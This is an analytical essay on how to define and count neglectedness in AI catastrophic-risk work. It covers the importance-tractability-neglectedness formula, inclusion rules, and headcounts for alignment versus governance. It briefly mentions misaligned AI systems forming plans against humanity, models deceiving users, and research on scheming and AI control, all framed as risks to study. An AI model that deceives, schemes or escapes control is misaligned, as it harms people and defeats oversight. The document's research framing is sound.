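# Defining and measuring how neglected AI catastrophic-risk work is

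## The framework and the two kinds of work being compared

Neglectedness is how few resources a problem receives. Some grantmakers and career advisers use it, together with importance and tractability, to judge where extra money or people would do the most good. They have used these three factors to compare causes as different as malaria and criminal justice reform. They also apply them to catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI), roughly the chance that advanced AI systems, or people using them, kill very large numbers of people or take control of society away from most people.

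A donor and a graduate choosing a job face the same question of where one more dollar or one more person would most reduce catastrophic risk from AI. The main candidates are research to make AI systems safe and work on the rules for building and using them. The choice depends on marginal value, meaning the good done by one more unit of a resource given what others already contribute. Marginal value can be low even in a field that has achieved a great deal.

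Philanthropists tend instead to pick causes out of familiarity, emotional connection or a reaction to recent events, according to Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* (2025), a statement of method from a grantmaker whose causes include AI risk. Job-seekers also have to consider their own skills. One donor's dollar buys the same things as another's, but workers differ in what they can do, so the best cause to fund may be the wrong one for a particular person to work on. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, made this point in an early guide, *A framework for strategically selecting a cause* (2013).

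### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in resources would solve. Mosquito nets, an example from 80,000 Hours, show how both differ from neglectedness. Malaria is important because eliminating it would spare a great many people. It is tractable because nets prevent infections and a charity with more money can hand out more nets. At first few people own a net, so the next shipment prevents a lot of illness. As money comes in, charities cover the worst-hit districts and move on to people at lower risk. Eventually almost everyone has a net. The nets still work as well as before, but another shipment does very little because other people have already done so much.

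A high score on one factor, or even two, is weak evidence that a problem is worth working on. A perpetual motion machine would supply free energy forever and hardly anyone is trying to build one, so the project looks both important and neglected, but it is impossible. 80,000 Hours also warned that GiveWell, a charity evaluator, had often found causes that looked uncrowded from the outside to be much less promising on closer study.

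A more direct method is to look up what past spending on each problem achieved and compare the results per dollar. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* recommends this wherever the data exist, but says it is extremely hard to do for political advocacy, because circumstances keep shifting; for original research, because nobody knows how long a discovery will take; and for any field without well-studied interventions. Work on AI risk is mostly advocacy and original research, so people use the rougher, less reliable framework instead. 80,000 Hours warns that different assumptions can greatly alter its conclusion.

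### Where the framework came from

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed the importance, tractability and neglectedness (ITN) framework around 2013 for GiveWell Labs, according to the EA Forum's *ITN framework* page. GiveWell Labs was the part of GiveWell that later became Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving.

In 2012 GiveWell Labs published a list of what makes a good philanthropic cause, now available as Open Philanthropy's *Strategic cause selection*. The list included a large gap between the world as it is and the world as it could be, a shortage of people able to close the gap through business or politics, and a shortage of other strong philanthropists. But it also included the point that if a field's existing funders keep backing excellent projects, that is some reason to think the field has room for more. A companion post from Open Philanthropy put global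 catastrophic risks among the first causes to investigate. According to the post, governments have some reason to prepare for catastrophes, but no natural interest group lobbies them to do so, and philanthropists were doing very little about any such risk except climate change.

By 30 May 2013, GiveWell (2013) planned to ask the same three questions about every cause: what the problem is, what anyone could do about it, and who else is working on it. It wanted to find causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding relative to their importance and tractability. That December, 80,000 Hours borrowed the factor names for career advice, using "uncrowded" for the factor about who else is working on a problem.

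In May 2014, Karnofsky acknowledged in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* that crowdedness involves several separate questions. A policy issue might get a lot of attention, interest-group money or philanthropic money without getting the others. It could have many academics studying it but almost no think tanks turning their findings into proposals. Much of the later difficulty in counting AI work involves these same distinctions.

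Owen Cotton-Barratt arrived at a quantitative version of the framework while trying to work out how much research is worth when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), written for the Future of Humanity Institute, a research group at Oxford, he found that the value of an extra dollar is the size of the benefit, multiplied by a term for the chance of success and divided by the resources already going in. This is close to the three factors. He had not set out to reproduce them and took the match as some evidence that the informal model was robust. The evidence is fairly modest because the derivation starts from an assumption he had argued for in earlier posts, that an extra dollar's chance of success falls in proportion to total spending so far. The post also doesn't reconcile its two measures of neglectedness, which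 are everything spent to date when there is a single funder and other funders' annual spending when there are several.

80,000 Hours adopted the quantitative version and renamed the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, where the framework originated, now puts significantly more weight on importance than it did a decade ago, and somewhat less on tractability, which it found hard to assess over the medium term. It still says the first dollars into a truly neglected field can have an especially large effect, but it will enter a crowded field if the problem is big enough.

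### What AI catastrophic risk covers

AI catastrophic risk includes loss of control, mass-casualty misuse and extreme concentration of power. Loss of control means AI systems pursue aims nobody intended and people can no longer stop or correct them. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* describes the worry as misaligned systems forming and carrying out plans that threaten humanity's ability to influence the world.

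In mass-casualty misuse, an AI system does what its user wants and helps them kill many people. Biological weapons are the usual example. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) reports an April 2026 warning from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an expert forum, that people need less expertise to misuse biology as AI gets better at tasks such as pathogen design. In extreme concentration of power, a small group could use AI to control a government or an economy so firmly that nobody else can weaken its control. This could happen without a rogue system or mass killing.

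Others draw the boundary differently. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has sections on loss of control, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. It also covers criminal uses of AI-generated content, reliability faults and effects on the labour market. Its contents list has no heading for concentration of power. The 80,000 Hours website lists power-seeking AI, extreme power concentration and catastrophic misuse as separate problems, with misuse in a lower tier of "emerging priorities".

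The boundary matters because a well-chosen narrow problem tends to look more pressing than a broad one. Combating malaria will look more pressing than global health because malaria is an especially promising part of global health. 80,000 Hours concedes that a motivated person could make a problem look more or less pressing just by redefining it. It recommends fixing the scope first, then judging importance and neglectedness for that same problem. Dividing the importance of every AI catastrophe by the number of people working on loss of control alone would make the work look much more pressing than it is.

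### What people in each field do all day

Technical alignment work is research and engineering meant to make advanced AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. Most people who do this work with existing systems spend most of their time programming. One might design a test for whether a model deceives its users and run it on current models. Another might produce a model that misbehaves in a known way so that colleagues can study the fault. Interpretability researchers study a model's internal workings and try to explain its behaviour in terms a human can follow. "Control" researchers assume that a model may be unsafe and look for ways to prevent harm even if it is.

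A smaller group works on theory. They choose a property that a safe algorithm should have, try to prove theorems about it, and look for algorithms that have it or ways to check for it. AI companies, universities and nonprofits employ both groups. 80,000 Hours notes that a lot of relevant academic work isn't labeled as safety work, which makes it harder to count.

Governance work is research, advocacy and public administration meant to shape the rules, institutions and agreements under which advanced AI is built and used. A policy researcher mostly reads, writes and talks to people. She might work out which tests a developer should have to run before releasing a model, which politicians would need to back such a rule, and how an agency would enforce it. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy and strategy research* cites the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington think tank, as an example.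 Its researchers began studying AI export controls in 2019, when few policymakers cared, and later testified to Congress about controls on hardware.

Inside government, congressional committee staff draft bills and brief members. Agency officials turn laws into enforceable rules and argue with other agencies over the details. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, for instance, administers the export controls on advanced chips. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* argues that this implementation work is often a bigger bottleneck than good ideas. If so, a headcount of think-tank researchers leaves out the part of governance where people may be scarcest.

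### Work on the border

Evaluations, which test whether a model can do something dangerous such as help with a cyberattack, are the clearest border case. In its guide to technical careers, 80,000 Hours counts such tests as technical safety research and cites the work of METR, a nonprofit that evaluated GPT-4. In its guide to policy careers, it counts methods for evaluating dangerous capabilities as research that informs policy. Both descriptions are fair, because an evaluator's daily work resembles an engineer's and regulators may use the results.

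Compute verification raises the same difficulty. It means checking how a developer uses the processing power that AI systems need, so that a government or treaty partner need not rely on the developer's word. Engineers build the tools, but the purpose is to make a rule enforceable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls this area technical AI governance and defines it as technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI. It includes finding where policymakers need to step in, assessing their options and supplying ways to enforce the rules they choose.

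Security work doesn't fit neatly into either category. An engineer who stops thieves from copying a model doesn't change its behaviour or write rules, but a stolen model could reach the people misuse researchers worry about. 80,000 Hours classifies research on security standards for advanced AI as policy. Field-building, which means training and recruiting people and helping new groups get started, can support both kinds of work. The Center for AI Safety does technical research, field-building and advocacy, so anyone counting has to guess how to split its staff or assign the whole organisation to one category.

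How an analyst classifies evaluators affects every later count. Counting them as technical workers makes governance look smaller, and counting them as governance workers does the reverse. Putting them in a separate category makes both fields look smaller. Including them in both makes both look larger, and adding the two totals then counts them twice. An analyst could defensibly classify evaluators by their daily tasks or by the purpose of their work, provided the same rule applies to both fields.

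### Three choices behind any claim of neglect

Judging one kind of work more neglected than the other requires three choices. The first is which resources to consider. People and annual spending are the obvious ones, but past work, money promised for later, politicians' attention and regulators' capacity also affect what the next dollar can do. The second is how to count, including who qualifies, over what period, and how to treat people whose work helps by accident. The third is what to compare the total with. Coefficient Giving compares research funding for tuberculosis with research funding for cancer, and then compares both with the deaths each disease causes. AI risk has no agreed equivalent of the death toll, so analysts have to pick a comparison, and the same field can look tiny or well supplied depending on which one they pick.

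## What "neglected" means and how it enters the formula

People define neglectedness in different ways. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness* (2017), Caspar Oesterheld takes three definitions from articles by 80,000 Hours:

- More resources would let people carry out more promising projects.
- You care about the problem much more than the rest of society does.
- Few people or dollars are going towards the problem now.

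Suppose only ten engineers in the world are building a device that would let inspectors check what a data centre is computing. A donor who worries about AI catastrophe more than most people do will think society undervalues this work. But no government will let anyone install the device, and the engineers have already done all they can in a laboratory, so an eleventh would add little. If two governments then agree to a trial, one more engineer could do a lot of good, even though the number of engineers and the donor's values haven't changed.

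The definitions can also give different results for a crowded field. Thousands of people might work on making chatbots follow instructions simply because customers will pay for it. The field would have plenty of staff even if those customers didn't care about catastrophe, and a new research method could still make good projects possible there.

Oesterheld thinks only the room for promising projects matters in itself. The other two definitions are useful because they give some indication of whether other people have already taken the best projects. They are also easier to measure, so he expects most people to rely on them in practice. They can mislead, because good projects run out faster in some fields than in others. 80,000 Hours adds that a low count is a good sign only if other people are staying away for bad reasons.

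### Caring more than society does

In *Neglectedness and impact* (80,000 Hours, 2014), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that if you care about an outcome K times as much as society does, then, other things equal, money spent on it should do about K times as much good, by your own standards, as money spent elsewhere.

In Christiano's model, society can invest in many things, all with diminishing returns, and it spreads its money so that the last dollar spent on each buys results it values equally. Suppose $1 million then buys either a new clinic or ten units of relief for farm animals, and society is indifferent between the two. Someone who cares ten times as much as society about animal suffering would value one unit of relief as much as a clinic. To her, spending the $1 million on relief is therefore worth ten times as much as spending it on a clinic.

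This argument requires an estimate of how much society cares, but not a count of staff or spending. 80,000 Hours suggests basing the estimate on the trade-offs society makes in simple cases. For a disaster that would kill a thousand people and destroy $1 billion of property, an analyst could look up what society pays elsewhere to save lives and protect buildings. The same reasoning applies to politicians deciding where to focus their attention.

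The argument only works for opportunities that society almost takes. If society has never seriously considered an idea, the idea may be bad. The comparison should also be with the marginal investor, the person who cares least about the cause but still thinks it is worth some money. This could greatly shrink the multiplier for AI risk. A new donor might care a hundred times as much as the average taxpayer but no more than the least committed existing donor, in which case K is 1.

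Regulation is a harder case. Society might be nearly indifferent to a new rule because its costs and benefits almost balance. Someone who cares more about the benefits than society does would then seem to get an infinite return from pushing for it. 80,000 Hours rejects that conclusion because other people with similar values are probably pushing for the rule already. It still thinks you have some extra reason to pursue regulatory change when your values differ from society's, but it couldn't say how much.

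### The formula

The formal version of the framework uses the count of people or dollars. 80,000 Hours considers marginal value hard to estimate in one go, so it splits it into three ratios, which *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* spells out. In shorthand they are:

- Importance: good done / % solved
- Tractability: % solved / % more resources
- Neglectedness: % more resources / extra unit

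Multiplying the factors cancels "% solved" and "% more resources", which leaves good done per extra unit of resources. The equation is true of any problem because it only multiplies and divides by the same quantities.

Suppose solving a problem completely would be worth 1,000 units of good, so that each 1% is worth 10. The field spends $100 million a year, and a 1% increase in spending would solve another 0.05% of the problem. An extra $1 million is a 1% increase, so it does 10 × 0.05 × 1 = 0.5 units of good. In a field that spent $10 million a year, the same $1 million would be a 10% increase, and the neglectedness factor would be ten times as large.

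The same thing is easier to analyse with a curve. Let R be the resources going into the problem, p(R) the share of the problem that they solve, and I the good done by solving all of it. The slope of the curve, p'(R), is the extra share that one more unit solves. So:

marginal value = I × p'(R)

Multiplying and dividing by R doesn't change the answer, and it produces the three factors:

marginal value = I × [R × p'(R)] × [1/R]

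Neglectedness is 1/R, the proportional increase in resources from adding one unit to R. Tractability is R × p'(R), the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. With resources counted in millions of dollars, R in the example is 100 and p'(R) is 0.0005, so tractability is 0.05 and neglectedness is 0.01. Multiplying the two together and then by 1,000 gives 0.5 again.

### Why a small field might be better

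The formula does not inherently favour a small field. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* gives the example of a pile of rubbish in a backyard, where the cost of hauling it away is roughly proportional to the amount. If every dollar removes the same amount, p'(R) is constant. Tractability then rises in proportion to R and exactly offsets the fall in 1/R, so knowing how much other people have spent doesn't help a donor.

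The size of a field becomes informative when returns diminish. The usual assumption is that they are logarithmic, so that each doubling of resources solves the same share of the problem. Write this as p(R) = k ln R, plus a constant, where k measures how readily the problem yields. The slope is k/R. Tractability is R × k/R, which is just k, however much money the field has. Marginal value becomes:

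marginal value = I × k × 1/R

Under logarithmic returns, if two problems are equally important and have the same k, the good done by the next dollar is proportional to 1/R. That dollar does ten times as much good in a field with $10 million as in one with $100 million. Doubling the funding achieves the same amount in either field, solving about 0.69k of the problem (k times the natural logarithm of 2). 80,000 Hours estimates tractability by asking what a doubling would achieve, which under logarithmic returns ranks problems in the same order as k.

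Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect roughly this pattern in research and in lobbying for a range of policy changes. A field might have ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, with the hard ones no more valuable on average than the easy ones. People who start with the easiest would spend $10 million on the first batch, $100 million on the second and $1 billion on the third. Each batch would do about as much good as the one before, at ten times the cost.

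Cotton-Barratt got similar curves when people picked the best value for money first and when they worked on everything at once, though returns fell more slowly in the second case. In one simulation of that case, with 100 problems each 5% harder than the last, doubling resources from 1,000 to 2,000 units cut the marginal return by a factor of about 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. As real-world evidence, he points to new drug approvals in the US, which have continued at a roughly steady rate while spending has grown exponentially. He acknowledges that a shortage of easy discoveries may be only part of the explanation.

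If returns are logarithmic, problems may differ fairly little in tractability. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* starts from a problem that one doubling of resources has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about a thousand times the resources, to get the same 10% chance. Most problems that people can solve at all are probably easier than that. One doubling would solve a problem ten times more tractable than the starting one, but such opportunities are rare. That leaves a hundredfold range for tractability, compared with a millionfold range on the 80,000 Hours scale for neglectedness. The argument doesn't apply to something like teleportation, where nobody knows how to begin.

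Returns may not be logarithmic, and other curves can make the count matter much less. Cotton-Barratt cites a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler that found a square-root pattern in young fields. On a square-root curve, a field with a tenth of the resources has only about 3.2 times the marginal value. *Pareto distributed opportunities imply isoelastic utility* reports that Open Philanthropy treats returns to grantmaking as logarithmic by default but modelled GiveWell's returns with a flatter curve in 2021. On that curve, the same field has about 2.4 times the marginal value. Very new fields may even have increasing returns while people learn and specialise, a point of Oesterheld's raised in the discussion of *A cause can be too neglected*.

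### What happens when the count changes

An inclusion rule is the stated test for which people, money or institutions count as working on a problem. Suppose an analyst adopts a wider rule and the field's counted resources rise from $100 million to $300 million. Nobody has been hired or fired, and an extra $1 million would pay for the same work as before.

| | Narrow rule | Wide rule |
|---|---|---|
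| Resources counted | $100 million | $300 million |
| Increase from an extra $1 million (neglectedness) | 1% | 0.33% |
| Share of the problem solved per 1% increase (tractability) | 0.05% | 0.15% |
| Share of the problem solved by the extra $1 million | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Neglectedness falls to a third, and tractability triples because a 1% increase is now $3 million instead of $1 million. In symbols, neglectedness becomes 1/(3R) and tractability becomes 3R × p'(R), so the threes cancel and the product stays the same. Any other multiple would also cancel, so people can disagree about who belongs in the count without disagreeing about how much good an extra dollar does.

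The cancellation depends on the analyst re-estimating tractability after changing the count. Skipping this step is tempting because 80,000 Hours calls tractability typically the hardest factor to score, and the argument for a hundredfold range makes it seem reasonable to treat two fields as equally tractable.

Suppose technical alignment and governance each have $100 million, and an extra $1 million would solve 0.05% of the same problem in either field. An analyst then counts company staff who make chatbots more reliable as part of alignment, which raises the alignment total to $300 million. If she doesn't change her estimate of tractability, she will conclude that an extra $1 million for alignment solves only 0.017% of the problem, a third of what it would solve in governance. A donor who trusted her might move money to governance even though nothing had changed in either field.

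There is usually no good reason to expect fields to be equally tractable under a narrow rule for counting resources. Suppose returns are k times the logarithm of all the work that helps, and the rule includes only a third of that work. A 1% increase in the counted resources increases the total by only 0.33%, so tractability is k/3, compared with k in a field where the rule includes everything. 80,000 Hours usually counts only work aimed at the problem and adjusts tractability for the rest.

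A higher count does sometimes give the analyst reason to lower her estimate of marginal value. She might discover that the other $200 million has already paid for the studies that the next $1 million was going to fund, so that $1 million would achieve less than she had thought.

### The 80,000 Hours scoring table

To avoid multiplying very large and very small numbers, 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale and adds the scores. Two points represent a factor of ten. The neglectedness scale is called a "crowdedness score", even though a higher score means a less crowded problem.

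| Score | Full-time staff | Direct spending per year | Active supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | up to 1 | up to $100,000 | up to 1,000 |
| 10 | 10 | $1 million | 10,000 |
| 8 | 100 | $10 million | 100,000 |
| 6 | 1,000 | $100 million | 1 million |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 10 million |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10 billion | 100 million |
| 0 | 1 million | $100 billion | 1 billion |

Each row treats one full-time worker as equivalent to $100,000 a year or 1,000 active supporters. Real fields won't match these rates. For example, a field with 1,000 staff who cost $300,000 each scores 6 on staff but about 5 on spending.

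When the columns disagree, the analyst is supposed to use the lowest score, on the grounds that that column represents most of the resources. This avoids counting both salaries and the people who earn them, but it also lets one generous count determine the result. A field with $10 million, 100 staff and a million supporters scores 6 because of the supporters, although it would score 8 on money or staff. The article's worked example seems to contain a mistake, because it gives a score of 4 to a problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff, but $10 billion scores 2 in the table.

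Tripling the count lowers a score by slightly less than one point. 80,000 Hours is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their total scores differ by at least four points, and it treats a gap of three or less as a close call. If a disputed inclusion rule triples one field's count, the resulting change in score is therefore well within the margin of error.

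80,000 Hours wrote most of the article in 2017 and made quick updates in October 2019. In a note in the current version, the organisation says that the article and its yardsticks for importance are not fully up to date with its thinking, but that it stands by the broad ideas.

### Whether anyone needs the factor

Some critics think neglectedness is redundant. They argue that anyone who can fill in all three ratios, which multiply to give the marginal value, must already know enough to estimate that value directly. If a trial shows how many infections $1 million of mosquito nets will prevent in a district, a donor can estimate p'(R) without knowing R, the amount everyone else spends on malaria.

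Defenders reply that the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. Most people couldn't say what share of the alignment problem another $1,000 would solve, but they might have some idea of what the field could do with twice as many researchers, and they can at least try to look up how much it spends. They can also check whether each part looks sensible. The critics answer that guessing the effect of a doubling takes much the same knowledge as guessing the effect of another $1,000.

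The critics are right about the logic, but AI risk has no evidence comparable to the mosquito-net trial, so splitting the guess into parts seems worthwhile. This only helps if someone estimates what doubling the resources would achieve. Oesterheld doubts that the strict definitions describe how people typically use the framework. If people count the resources and assume an ordinary level of tractability, their conclusion depends on the count alone. For a grant with a budget and a plan, it would usually be better to ask what the money will buy.

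The formula does not work when a problem has no resources. Any addition to zero is an infinite percentage increase, so neglectedness is infinite. Tractability, R × p'(R), is zero if the slope is finite. Their product has no definite value, even though the first dollar may do an ordinary amount of good. Someone could also exploit this by picking out one poor person whom nobody is helping, calling help for her a separate cause and declaring it infinitely neglected, although helping her does no more good than helping her neighbour.

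The framework is more reliable when the new money is small compared with existing spending. 80,000 Hours avoids totals of zero by assuming that every problem gets at least $1 million unless a comprehensive search shows otherwise. But very small totals can mislead too. In the discussion of *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range*, one commenter points out that nobody had worked on a Covid-19 vaccine when the disease appeared, yet going from $1 million to $2 million would not have solved the problem. Another commenter, who had assessed adaptation to extreme heat as a cause for donors, found no organisation working on it, so there was nowhere to send the money until somebody founded one.

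## Deciding whose work counts

An analyst counting the people who work on AI catastrophic risk first has to decide whom to include. She could judge by what people say their work is for, whether their employer presents itself as a safety organisation, what the work consists of, or how much it is likely to reduce the risk. A researcher at a safety nonprofit who studies how to catch deceptive models counts under all four criteria. Some criteria would exclude people who may help without meaning to, or without saying so, while others would include them.

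### Four tests on five hard cases

In the cases below, robustness means that a system keeps working when its inputs are noisy or someone is trying to fool it. Model weights are the numbers a thief would need to copy a trained model.

| | Stated aim | Employer's label | Content of the work | Expected effect on the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company engineer training a model to refuse dangerous requests | Counts if she says she wants to prevent a catastrophe | Counts if she is on a safety team | Counts | Small if people can easily get a similar model that doesn't refuse |
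| Academic working on robustness | Usually doesn't count | Usually doesn't count | Depends on the kind of AI system | Depends on whether the methods work on far more advanced AI |
| Official drafting general AI rules | Counts in part, at most | Counts if the agency is on the analyst's list | The parts about dangerous systems count | Possibly large |
| Security engineer protecting model weights | Usually doesn't count | Usually doesn't count | Depends on whether the definition covers security | Large if thieves would have misused the model |
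| Safety result that also makes products better | Counts if the researchers present it as safety work | Depends on who produced it | Depends on how the definition treats general reliability | Possibly negative, if it speeds up dangerous capabilities |

Stated aims are an imperfect way to decide whose work counts, because people do identical work for different reasons. Two engineers might run the same refusal training, one because she worries about bioweapons and the other because his manager worries about lawsuits, and the model would refuse the same requests either way. Motives still matter a bit, since someone who worries about catastrophe will probably choose more relevant projects and stick with them when customers lose interest.

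Many researchers don't mention a protective aim. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten AI conferences by title and abstract, to see how safety and ethics research deals with harm to Black people. Of the 2,182 papers classified as safety research, 37% described no harm of any kind in the abstract.

An employer's label is easier to look up. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) lists organisations that work on AI safety and estimates the number of relevant full-time staff at each. A commenter who does technical safety work in academia objected that this counts only people at AI safety organisations, who are probably far fewer than all those working on AI safety. McAleese agreed that the total was a proxy. Counting by employer can also include too many people. Someone at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence,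 which the list credited with 25 full-time staff, guessed that perhaps a quarter of them did work relevant to governing very advanced AI.

The content test requires a written definition. Silva counted research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control. By that definition, an academic who makes a chatbot harder to trick is doing safety research, but one who makes an image classifier harder to trick is doing reliability research. Silva also excluded general reliability improvements, so a result that mostly makes products work better wouldn't count.

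Other studies of content use wider definitions. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched for 114 safety keywords and had a language model check the matches. Their safety category includes robustness and explainability in general. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, counted technical and policy research on every stage of a generative AI product's life, including its behaviour after release. What gets counted also depends on which sources an analyst searches. Silva covered only main-track conference papers, while *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* included preprints and posts on the Alignment Forum, a site where researchers publish informally.

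Classifiers disagree even when the definition is fixed. Silva used a second pass to judge how central safety was to each candidate paper, and dropped almost a third of them. When a different language model repeated this step on a sample of safety and ethics papers, its decisions matched the original ones 85% of the time, but much of that agreement could be due to chance because most papers pass.

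A donor ultimately cares about the expected effect of the work. The security engineer might do more good than anyone else in the table by stopping a criminal group from copying a model that can help design a pathogen. An official who gets one clause into a general AI law, letting a regulator inspect models, might achieve more than a team of specialists. But nobody can measure these effects with much confidence.

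Content seems the best of the four tests for comparing alignment with governance, mainly because other people can read the definition and dispute it. The analyst can then use rough weights to account for effect, so that a day of general robustness research counts for less than a day spent on deceptive models.

### Direct and indirect effort

80,000 Hours uses something close to the stated-aim test. It distinguishes direct effort, which is work by groups consciously focused on a problem, from indirect effort, which is help from people with other goals. It usually scores neglectedness on direct effort alone, because indirect effort is hard to measure and its usefulness is even harder to judge.

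80,000 Hours gives the example of ageing. Very few research institutes try to prevent the causes of physical ageing rather than treat its results, such as cancer and stroke. But biomedical researchers with far more money answer related questions and develop better methods, and it thinks most progress on ageing probably comes from them. Ageing looks extremely neglected if an analyst counts only the institutes.

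80,000 Hours corrects for this by giving such a problem a lower tractability score. Suppose the institutes spend $100 million a year and the useful part of biomedical research is worth another $900 million. Doubling the institutes' budgets raises the total by only 10%, which under logarithmic returns solves about a seventh as much of the problem as doubling the total would.

The stated reason for the correction is that other groups will already have tried many of the promising approaches. 80,000 Hours also accepts counting everyone and weighting their effort by how directly it targets the problem. This should give roughly the same answer if the analyst uses the same weights for neglectedness and tractability.

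### Leech's estimate of the academic contribution

A 2017 estimate put the number of people working on AI safety below 100. Gavin Leech thought such figures were too low because they left out academics with no connection to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its time and money. In *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020), he tried to find a lower bound for what those academics add.

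He started from an estimate of 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists working on AI, then estimated how much of their work was relevant:

relevant share = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

- C is the share of AI work on capabilities, meaning work to make systems more able.
- S is the share on short-term safety.
- CS is the share of capabilities work that overlaps with short-term safety.
- SL is the share of short-term safety work that also helps people control extremely advanced AI.

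Finally, Leech assumed that a unit of this adjacent work was 80% less effective than a unit of dedicated work, a discount he deliberately set very high. He concluded that academia's contribution was at least of the same order as the dedicated field's. He was confident that this contribution was notable but had little confidence in the numbers.

In an example with invented percentages, 90,000 academics do 80% of their work on capabilities and 5% on short-term safety, and both overlaps are 10%. The relevant share is 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 1.3%, which is equivalent to 1,170 people. The 80% discount reduces this to the equivalent of 234 dedicated researchers. Halving both overlaps reduces the 234 to 81. For comparison, an annual review of the dedicated field covered about 110 researchers who published in 2019.

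The estimate is proportional to SL, which appears in both terms. If work on current systems doesn't help us control much more advanced ones, SL is zero and so is the academic contribution, however many academics there are. Leech thought at least some of the work would transfer, and pointed to inverse reinforcement learning, a way of inferring what someone wants from their behaviour, which academics had developed since 2004. He also left out industry, non-technical academics and the best-known university safety groups, which made his estimate more conservative.

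The safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that alignment probably needs focused attention, and that people with other goals probably won't help much with some of its core problems. He noted that Leech had listed nine academic contributions from two decades, then rated two pieces of dedicated work from 2019 as more significant. Shlegeris guessed that the dedicated field did about 70% of the work, weighted by value, which would mean a discount much larger than 80%. With the invented numbers above and 110 dedicated researchers, the discount would be about 96%.

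Academia would still account for 30% of the total, a bit under half of what the dedicated field contributed. This is arguably the same order of magnitude, so the two differed more on how much the average academic contributed than on how much academia contributed as a whole.

Another commenter said that almost any cause gets this kind of help. A huge number of academics study animals, for example, but it would be odd to conclude that animal welfare isn't neglected. Indirect work should lower AI's rank among causes only if it helps AI more than the alternatives, and the same applies to ranking alignment against governance. Leech didn't think his estimate changed AI safety's priority, because even the larger field was tiny next to investment in AI capabilities.

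The 2020 figures are now mostly of historical interest. Leech expected academia to do more safety work over time, which fits Silva's finding that safety's share of accepted conference papers rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Applied to 90,000 academics with an 80% discount, those shares would be equivalent to 90 dedicated researchers in 2020 and about 1,150 in 2025. This update is crude because a share of papers isn't a share of working time, dedicated organisations wrote some of the papers, and research on highly capable models may deserve a smaller discount.

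Leaving out industry is also harder to justify now. Leech cited figures suggesting that commercial AI research was about a tenth as large as academic research. In Strauss and colleagues' sample, five AI companies produced 383 safety and reliability papers between January 2020 and March 2025, while six universities produced 795.

### Drawing the problem narrowly

An analyst can make a field look almost empty by choosing a narrow category. Only 14 of Silva's 2,182 safety papers are in the scheming and deception category, while 761 are in interpretability. Some of the interpretability researchers presumably hope to recognise a scheming model by examining its internals, so a donor who looked only at the 14 papers might overestimate how neglected one of the most frightening risks is.

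Splitting a problem up doesn't make the next dollar more useful. Suppose solving a problem would do 1,000 units of good, the problem receives $100 million a year, and we divide it into ten equal parts. Each part gets $10 million, so an extra $1 million increases its funding by 10% instead of 1%. But solving one part does only 100 units of good. If tractability is the same, the tenfold rise in neglectedness and the tenfold fall in importance cancel. An analyst who uses $10 million for the spending but keeps 1,000 units for the importance will overrate the next dollar tenfold.

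Problems have unequal parts, so some narrow problems really are better to work on, as malaria is within global health. But an analyst should compare research on scheming with something similarly narrow, such as work on rules that require companies to test for scheming and report it, rather than with the whole of AI governance.

The choice of risks also affects whose work counts. If the estimate of importance covers only loss of control, an engineer who trains a model to refuse bioweapon requests is mostly working on a different problem. If it includes mass-casualty misuse, her work counts, and so does that of an official writing rules against such misuse.

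### Using one rule for both fields

Suppose 300 people work on alignment at universities and nonprofits and 500 at AI companies, while 300 work on governance at think tanks and 400 in government. These invented numbers illustrate how much it can matter if a counting rule treats the two fields differently.

| Who counts | Alignment | Governance |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody in companies or government | 300 | 300 |
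| Everyone | 800 | 700 |
| Company staff but not government staff | 800 | 300 |
| Government staff but not company staff | 300 | 700 |

The alignment and governance fields are about the same size if the analyst counts both company staff and government officials, or neither. If she counts company staff but not officials, governance looks almost three times as neglected as alignment. If she counts officials but not company staff, alignment looks more than twice as neglected as governance.

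She could easily do this by accident. Company safety teams publish papers under their own names, while an official who spends a third of her time on the dangerous-capability parts of a general AI law may never describe herself as working on catastrophic risk. An early version of McAleese's list included OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff in both fields but Anthropic staff only on the technical side. After a commenter questioned the choice of companies, McAleese said he would add more to the non-technical side.

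A single definition can still cover some kinds of work more broadly than others. Silva's safety category has 398 papers on alignment training, which companies also use to make chatbots more helpful, and only 21 on policy and governance. Another 140 papers, on regulation and standards, are in the ethics category. This split may be reasonable for comparing safety with ethics, but using the safety category to compare alignment with governance would include general-purpose technical work and leave out most work on general rules. Counting papers at machine learning conferences also misses a lot of governance work, since policy researchers often publish reports and officials may publish nothing.

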